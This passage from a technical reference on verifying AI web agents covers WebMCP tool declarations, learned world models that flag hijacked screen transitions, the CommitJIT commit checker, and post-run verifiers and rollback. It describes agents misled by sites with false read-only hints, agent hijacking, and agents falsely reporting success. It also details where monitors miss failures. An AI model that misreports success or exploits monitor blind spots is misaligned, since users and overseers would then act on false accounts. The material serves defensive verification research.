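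The shop could easily keep to the contract, because its server has the final price and can refuse any order above the limit it received. The $53 order would fail even if nobody had predicted the extra $6. A prepaid card has the same effect without the shop's help, but a contract could also cover actions that don't involve money, such as sending an email only to one named person.

Contracts like this are still only a proposal. Jiang, Xi and colleagues want a future standard to include preconditions, postconditions and permissions, but the functions they list for their prototype have only types and English descriptions.

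### What WebMCP lets a site declare

WebMCP, a proposal led by Google and Microsoft, would build typed actions into browsers. A page registers "tools" that an agent can call. In the declarative version, a developer adds attributes to an ordinary HTML form, such as the flight search form in InfoQ's (2026) example. In the imperative version, a script registers a function with its name, an English description and a schema that lists the inputs and their types.

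*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) gives the example of a tool called book_flight. Its inputs are a flight's identifier and the number of passengers, so an agent cannot use it to set a price limit. The schema also accepts a booking for 2.5 passengers, because it requires only that the passenger count be a number.

A developer can also attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data, that its output may contain untrusted text, or that it has serious real-world consequences. The last hint lets a browser ask the user before booking a flight. The documentation doesn't describe a way to state preconditions or effects. Chrome is adding an optional schema for a tool's output. A checker would most need to know the results of tools that change data, but Klepper and Beaufort advise developers to omit the schema for those tools to save tokens.

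The hints can also be false. The specification warns that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". Apple's WebKit team cited this warning in an objection quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*. Google's security guidance (2026) tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes data unless its description or hints clearly state otherwise. This default is sensible if a developer forgot the hint, but a malicious site can label an order-placing tool as read-only.

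### WebMCP in late 2026

Google released an early preview of WebMCP in February 2026 and later opened an origin trial, in which websites sign up to test an unfinished browser feature with real visitors. The trial was still running in late November. Microsoft also ran an origin trial for its Edge browser, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gives November 17 as the end date. The specification, *WebMCP*, is a draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and is not a W3C standard.

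Browser makers disagree about WebMCP. WebKit's developers publicly opposed it in June. According to Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, Mozilla supports the idea of the imperative version but wants changes.

Farolino was writing in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group. The group had not reached a decision by late November. In an interim comment in October, it acknowledged that WebMCP addresses real problems, because agents that work by clicking can be slow, brittle and expensive. But the group worried that sites would describe their functions to agents in a form that people and screen readers cannot access. Some members also feared that developers would put less effort into making the page itself accessible.

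### Who writes the declarations

Large platforms can make adoption much faster because one company's work can cover many sites. Yoav Weiss, who deploys WebMCP on Shopify storefronts, told the W3C reviewers that these shops already have tools for searching the catalogue, managing orders and looking up store policies. Google (2026) names Expedia, Booking.com, Instacart and Target among the companies experimenting with WebMCP.

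In August, Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of imperative tools during Chrome's trial, compared with about 20,000 of declarative ones. A page can register its tools again on every visit, so the imperative count does not mean that millions of sites have adopted WebMCP. The declarative count is uncertain because the notes of a meeting that same week give it as a couple of million.

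If a site's owner doesn't write the functions, outsiders could, much as volunteers maintain browser extensions. Jiang, Xi and colleagues see this as a way to get started. But outsiders cannot see the server's code, so any contract they wrote would be little more than a guess about what the server does.

### What rewards honest declarations

A site can mislead an agent through omissions alone. *What a website chooses to tell an agent*, by the web-agent company TinyFish, points out that a site with twelve forms might declare only three. A search tool might list some product categories but leave out "clearance", so the agent never finds the cheapest goods.

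Earlier systems of machine-readable labels had mixed results. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, which W3C adopted in 2002, let sites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable description, which gave sites a reason to supply one but little reason to make it accurate. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in about a third of some 33,000 descriptions. Thousands of sites had used the same invalid text, which people recommended for getting cookies past the browser.

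Schema.org, a vocabulary that the main search engines launched in 2011, has done much better. Sites use it to label information such as prices and ratings. Search engines can display this information in their results, which brings visitors to the site, and they can penalize a site whose labels contradict the visible page.

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has let developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes adoption of these labels as slow.

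Schema.org's history suggests that sites will declare actions accurately if accuracy brings them customers and someone checks. Actions are harder to check than prices. A search engine can read a price on the page, but someone has to place orders to find out what place_order does. Google or Shopify could afford to do that on a sample of shops. Customers would also help, since a shop that promised to charge at most $50 and charged $53 would have trouble defending itself. A shop that gave only an English description would have an easier excuse. The W3C slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* ask whether a site could "deflect blame onto the agent for misinterpreting the tool".

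### Should agents adapt to websites, or websites to agents?

Some people would rather improve the agents and the pages than add a separate interface. An agent that can use any page doesn't need the page owner's cooperation, and it can see the clearance section that a tool might omit. WebKit's developers argue that if an agent finds a page hard to use, the fix belongs in HTML and in ARIA, the attributes that describe a page to screen readers. Such fixes would help people with disabilities too, as Grigsby (2026) also argues in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*.

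Supporters of typed actions reply that better labels would still leave the agent clicking through many steps, any of which can go wrong. Idan Levin reported in the W3C review that agents working through the page used about 5 to 10 times as many tokens per task as agents using WebMCP, and took 4 to 5 times as long, in a benchmark from Levin's own company. Weiss doubts that HTML could ever have built-in terms for everything sites do. Farolino adds that Apple's assistant, Siri, operates Mac apps through functions the apps' developers declare, even though those apps are known for being accessible.

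Agents that can use any page have the stronger case for everyday browsing, because they already work on sites that will never declare their actions. Typed actions are clearly better for verification because they supply the terms needed to state a rule such as the $50 limit, and a contract can have the server that sets the price enforce that limit. A checker could use better HTML labels to identify the button that places an order, but not to determine what the order will cost.

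Typed actions protect a user only if the agent cannot bypass them. A shop may offer place_order with a price limit while its page still has an "express checkout" button, and an agent that can click the button can ignore the limit. To enforce the limit, the browser would have to restrict the agent to declared tools, at least for purchases. The agent then could not buy anything from shops that declare none. Google (2026) notes that an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has tools. A user might therefore learn only at the end of a search that the agent is not allowed to buy the cheapest T-shirt.

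## Predicting the next screen and checking results afterwards

Most sites don't specify what their buttons do, so an agent needs another way to tell a safe click from a harmful one. Developers can train a world model on millions of recorded actions to predict the next screen, or they can let the agent click and then check the result. The best learned model now recognizes an unexpected screen about as well as leading general-purpose AI models, and result checks catch most false reports of success in some tests. But a model that is usually right can still mispredict a particular click, such as one that places an order, and a result check happens only after the click has taken effect, when the shop may already have charged the card.

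### How a model learns to predict screens

A learned world model of an interface predicts what comes next, given the current screen and an action. According to *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), some models predict a text description, some an image, and some the code that draws the next screen. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also covers models of desktop software, including one for programs where a document's contents must persist through a long series of actions.

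Before the agent clicks, the world model can predict the outcome, and a second model can compare that prediction with the user's rule. The agent clicks only if the prediction passes. This is the formal check described at the start of this reference, with a learned model in place of the transition relation T. SeerGuard, a 2026 system for phone agents, predicts an action's consequences as text before the agent acts.

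Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, use a world model after the action instead. Their model, LGWM, learned from 1.85 million recorded transitions, each consisting of a screenshot, an action and the next screenshot. Training works as follows:

1. An encoder divides the first screenshot into 512 patches and describes each one as a list of numbers.
2. A predictor takes these numbers and the action, including the position of a tap, and produces numbers for the expected next screen.
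3. A copy of the encoder converts the actual next screenshot into numbers in the same way.
4. The training program adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Patches that changed count eight times as much as the rest, because most of a screen usually stays the same.

Nobody has to label the training examples. About three quarters of them came from Android apps and the rest from MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web tasks.

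Once the agent has acted, LGWM compares the predicted numbers ẑ with the observed numbers z:

*surprise = 1 − cos(ẑ, z)*

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that the action led somewhere unexpected.

### The right screen after the wrong action

A login page is normal after a tap on "Sign in" but suspicious after a tap on "View order". Zhang and colleagues built a test from 222 pairs of cases like these. Each pair shows the same login screen once after a fitting action and once after an unrelated one, so a detector that uses only the resulting screen cannot do better than chance.

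The results are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked transition scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| System | How it reaches a decision | AUC | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Judges the two screens and the action | 0.995 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Judges the two screens and the action | 0.988 | Not reported |
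| LGWM | Compares predicted and observed numbers | 0.987 | 0.017 seconds |
| gWorld-8B | Renders its prediction for a second model to compare | 0.885 | 113 seconds |
| Code2World | Renders its prediction for a second model to compare | 0.870 | 93 seconds |

The times for gWorld-8B and Code2World exclude the second model. Three people who judged 40 of the examples averaged 0.958. LGWM is therefore accurate and fast enough to check every step, unlike the rendering models.

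An unexpected screen may be harmless, as when a notification appears. LGWM's surprise score was almost useless for telling hijacked transitions from harmless surprises, with an AUC of 0.513. A small additional classifier, trained on labelled examples, reached an AUC of 0.953 by using the direction of the difference between ẑ and z instead of its size.

LGWM is much less reliable at predicting the next screen than at flagging problems. When the researchers ranked about 100 candidate screens by similarity to its prediction, the true next screen came first 68.3 percent of the time. When they replaced the recorded tap with a tap on a different target, the new prediction was at least as close to the real outcome as the original prediction in about a fifth of cases. A checker that must distinguish "Place order" from "Cancel" needs a much lower error rate.

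### Why average accuracy does not clear a single click

An AUC of 0.987 measures how well the model ranks attacks above harmless actions across many test cases. Whoever deploys the model still has to choose how much surprise triggers an alarm. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also stops more harmless actions.

Even in a well-chosen setting, a model's accuracy is only an average. Suppose 99 of 100 shops charge the total they display and one adds $6 afterwards. If agents visit the shops equally often, a model that always predicts the displayed total is 99 percent accurate, but it is wrong about every order at the hundredth shop. An attacker can also seek out pages where the model fails.

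LGWM also predicts only one outcome, whereas a safety proof has to cover every outcome a click can have. A different model could output a set of outcomes, but someone would have to show that the set was complete.

Learned models have one advantage over formal ones when nobody can inspect the server. A model trained on many checkouts could learn that shops often add shipping at the last step, and warn the agent before it clicks. A sound formal model without information about the server could not rule out an added charge, so it would block every order. For a small purchase such as a T-shirt, an imperfect warning is more useful than blocking the order.

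### How CommitJIT checks an action

A verifier that evaluates the rule after the click does not need a transition relation to predict the resulting state, but it still has to determine what that state is.

The simplest approach is to look at the next screen. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained a phone agent to describe the effect it expects from each action and then compare that description with the next screenshot. The only possible verdicts are "success" and "no change", and every failure in the training data left the screen unchanged. This helps when a tap does not register, but it is poorly suited to catching a tap that places the wrong order, because the screen does change.

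Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, presents a more thorough system called CommitJIT, a program that runs around an existing agent. It leaves browsing mostly unchecked and concentrates on commits, Abrich's term for state-changing actions such as submitting a form. A typical office task has 15 to 60 actions but only one to three commits. At each commit, CommitJIT does the following:

1. Before the click, it applies fixed rules. For example, names and amounts must match the documents that the user supplied, no written policy may forbid the action, and nothing may cover the button. This takes less than 0.005 seconds.
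2. It writes a "pending" entry to a log on disk and lets the agent click.
3. It looks for evidence that the change is correct. Depending on the application, it may inspect the screen, reopen the saved record, read the record in a separate session or query the database.
4. If the record is wrong, it sends the agent the exact difference and allows up to two repairs. If that fails, it hands the task to a person.

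The log also helps when a connection fails before the server replies. CommitJIT can check the site for the pending record before letting the agent retry, which avoids a duplicate order if the site lists the first one.

With the $50 order, the displayed $47 would pass the rules applied before the click. Afterwards, CommitJIT could open the order history, find $53 and report the error. The user would then know to cancel the order, but the shop would already have accepted it.

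### Why a check at every step stops good runs

Abrich argues against having an AI model review every action. Suppose the reviewer wrongly objects to a harmless step with probability e, so it lets the step through with probability 1 − e. If its mistakes are independent, it lets all T steps of a harmless run through with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore:

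*1 − (1 − e)ᵀ*

With e = 0.05 and T = 25, the reviewer lets a harmless run finish without interruption with probability 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.277, so it interrupts 72.3 percent of harmless runs.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the steps often take place in the same application. A reviewer that misreads an unfamiliar colour scheme may flag many screens in one run and none in another. Without independence, a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step could interrupt anywhere from 5 to 100 percent of 25-step runs. In Abrich's own test on recordings of desktop tasks, a reviewer that checked every step stopped all 63 successful runs.

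If CommitJIT checks only K commits, each with false-alarm probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most Kα. For two commits and α = 0.05, the limit is 10 percent. This limit holds even if the false alarms are not independent.

Abrich also claims that checking only commits catches every error in stored data that checking every step would catch, because only commits change that data. This is true by definition, but the software must recognize every commit. A site can change data during what looks like browsing, for example by saving a draft as the agent types or canceling a subscription when the agent opens a link.

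Fewer false alarms can also mean more missed failures. At its most lenient setting, a small visual model that checked only commits stopped 17.5 percent of the successful runs in the same desktop recordings, but caught only 26.3 percent of the 57 failures. In 105 runs over a Windows remote desktop, where it received compressed video of the screen, CommitJIT prevented every save to a wrong record but stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. Some of those stops happened because the image shifted by one or two pixels.

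CommitJIT can adjust its alarm threshold as results show which commits were correct. A proof shows that, over n commits with known results, the average error rate stays within (1 + γ)/(γn) of the chosen target, where γ sets the size of each adjustment. With γ = 0.15 and n = 59, as in one of Abrich's tests, that margin is 13 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the average, so any particular commit can still be wrong.

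### What one screenshot cannot show

CommitJIT reopens records because the visible window may omit the fact that determines success. Let Y be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, S the visible contents of the window and O the screenshot. If the deciding fact is off-screen, Abrich's second proposition is:

*I(Y; O | S) = 0*

The left side is the information that the screenshot adds about success once the visible contents are known. It follows that, for any judge that uses only the screenshot:

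*P(accept and failed | S) = P(accept | S) × P(failed | S)*

Suppose a shop displays the same "Thank you" page whether it records an order at the correct price of $47 or at $53. If one order in ten is recorded at $53 and the judge accepts 80 percent of these pages, then 8 percent of all orders are wrong but accepted. A better vision model would not help, because the two pages are identical.

Screenshots are still useful evidence, since success is more likely after a "Thank you" page than after an error message. The proposition applies only to outcomes that look the same. The same problem arose earlier with two servers that send identical pages but charge different amounts.

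Models that judge from screenshots alone often misjudge whether an agent completed its task. In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) gave vision models only the task and the final screenshot from runs on a Mac. The best judge was right 73 percent of the time, although newer models would probably do better. Abrich's small visual model scored an AUC of 0.523 from one screenshot, close to chance. A version that compared the first and last screenshots reached 0.79 on four applications it had not seen in training. Abrich attributes many of its remaining misses to files, mail folders and settings that neither screenshot showed.

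### What CommitJIT achieved

Abrich's main measure is the silent error rate, the share of runs in which the system accepts a report of success even though the agent failed or broke a policy. A system can reduce this rate to zero by accepting nothing, so the table also gives verified completions, the share of runs that the system correctly accepted.

| Benchmark | Runs | Silent errors, without → with CommitJIT | Verified completions, without → with CommitJIT |
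|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench (business software with policies) | 44 | 95.5% → 27.3% | 4.5% → 6.8% |
| HealthAdminBench, selected tasks | 52 | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% |
| HealthAdminBench, all tasks, no clinic policies supplied | 135 | 32.6% → 17.8% | 6.7% → 3.7% |
| OS-Harm (harmful behaviour on a desktop) | 20 | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| ERPBench (business management software) | 16 | 31.3% → 0% | 68.8% → 81.3% |
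| MedHarnessBench (clinical tasks) | 12 | 91.7% → 0% | 8.3% → 0% |

On ST-WebAgentBench, CommitJIT mostly turned silent errors into visible ones. Silent errors fell from 42 to 12, while the number of correct runs it accepted rose from two to three. This is useful in an office where someone can finish the remaining work, but it does not make the agent much more capable.

CommitJIT was so cautious that it handed 45 of the 52 HealthAdminBench runs to a person, including 17 that were correct. On MedHarnessBench, it accepted nothing because it could check that the agent had saved a note but not whether the clinical judgement was right.

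The improvement might also be smaller against a more careful baseline agent. The main comparisons count an agent without CommitJIT as claiming success whenever it finishes. An agent that could say "I am not sure" might have avoided some silent errors without additional software.

Abrich has retracted one result. The first version of the paper reported that, after a crash partway through a batch, agents without CommitJIT duplicated a record in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Agents with CommitJIT created no duplicates. But the agents without it had received only the page's buttons, links and form fields, not its text, so they often could not tell that they had already saved the record. When Abrich gave every agent the page text and notes that lasted until the crash, none created a duplicate in 32 runs. CommitJIT still needed fewer calls to an AI model, 100 compared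 with 280.

A separate test of lost replies and expired logins still uses the weaker baseline. Agents without CommitJIT created duplicates in 9 of 48 runs, and agents with it created none. Abrich acknowledges that this test needs the same correction.

Abrich also founded and runs the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it. The detailed retraction is a good sign, but it also shows how much a baseline can affect such results. The other figures would be much more convincing if researchers without a commercial interest replicated them.

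CommitJIT seems to cope well with software updates, which are a major problem for formal models. It completed 93.3 percent of 60 tasks on four applications that had been updated, with no silent errors. A competing tool using the same AI model completed as many but reported two failures as successes.

### Verifiers that examine a finished run

Other verifiers run only after the agent has finished the whole task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft Research's Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and uses them to judge whether the run met it. A separate pass looks for side effects the user did not request, such as an extra item in the basket.

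The verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, can read files, databases and settings on the machine the agent used, as well as screenshots. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It reports success only if every essential requirement is met, and abstains if it cannot settle the question.

The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier accepts as successes.

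| Verifier | Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | Two sets of web tasks | 1%, 8% |
| WebJudge | The same two sets | 22%, 40% |
| WebVoyager's judge | The same two sets | 45%, 60% |
| VeriCUA | Android, desktop and scientific software | 7.7%, 13.9%, 5.4% |
| Judge that sees only the final screenshot | The same three environments | 15.4%, 27.9%, 24.8% |

Part of the Universal Verifier's lead comes from its newer AI model. When Rosset and colleagues gave WebVoyager's judge the same model, its rates fell to 10 and 28 percent. The Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the runs that people considered successful. These wrong rejections matter more when telling a user whether an order went through than when selecting training examples, because a user who believes an order failed may place it again.

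The figures for the Universal Verifier and VeriCUA are not directly comparable. Rosset and colleagues measured errors against the judgments of people who had seen the same recordings as the verifier. If a $53 charge never appeared on the screen, both the people and the verifier could count the run as a success, and the false-positive rate would not include it. Sun and colleagues used each benchmark's official checker, which inspects the resulting state of the software. They attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on the desktop tasks to errors in the official checker's labels. Correcting those errors would reduce the false-positive rate on these tasks from 13.9 to about 5 percent.

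On Android tasks, VeriCUA could decide 45 percent of runs from the interface alone and 82 percent when it could also read files and databases, without producing more false positives. In one case, an agent had recorded three clips when the user wanted one video. The phone's stored media revealed the mistake, which both simpler verifiers had missed.

A different system named VeriCUA, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), trains a model to choose what to inspect and when to stop. The trained model agreed with the official result 74.08 percent of the time on average, compared with 68 to 70 percent for larger models without this training. But inspecting a live application by opening menus and pages changes its state, so the verifier gets only one attempt at each final state during training.

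An agent's user could apply these methods to files on their own computer, but not to read a shop's database. The closest substitute is the order history, which shows whatever the shop's server sends.

### When rollback or a copy helps

Checking results afterwards cannot prevent an agent from breaking a rule during a run. If a click breaks the $50 rule, the software can at best find a way back to an acceptable state, and there may not be one.

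TaskVM, the prototype in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), divides actions into three groups. Clearing a draft is reversible. A message sent by mistake is "compensatable", because the agent can send a correction even though it cannot make the recipient forget the original. A completed payment is marked irreversible instead of being given a misleading "undo" button. In a small test of reversible actions, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials, so even actions that are reversible in principle evidently were not always undone successfully.

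Rollback works best when software has saved everything that might change. In the OS-Harm test, CommitJIT kept the original files and sent the agent's changes to a copy. It restored the originals seven times, and the silent error rate fell from 35 to 5 percent with no drop in verified completions. In an earlier version, conservative completion checks had cut verified completions from 55 to 20 percent. Restoring files would not recall an email or retrieve data that the agent had already sent.

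A dry run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software, can prevent harm instead of repairing it. The agent acts on the copy, a verifier inspects the result, and the real data changes only if the result is acceptable. This gives strong protection if the copy contains everything covered by the rule being checked and cannot send anything outside the sandbox. Keeping the checked files is safer than repeating the clicks on the originals, because the second run may turn out differently.

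A document on the user's computer can meet these conditions, but an online order does not, because its outcome depends on the shop's server. The shop could offer a test checkout that used its real prices without charging a card, but the user's software cannot create one. The agent therefore needs a limit or an approval before it clicks to pay. Checking afterwards is useful mainly for finding a mistake while the shop will still cancel the order.
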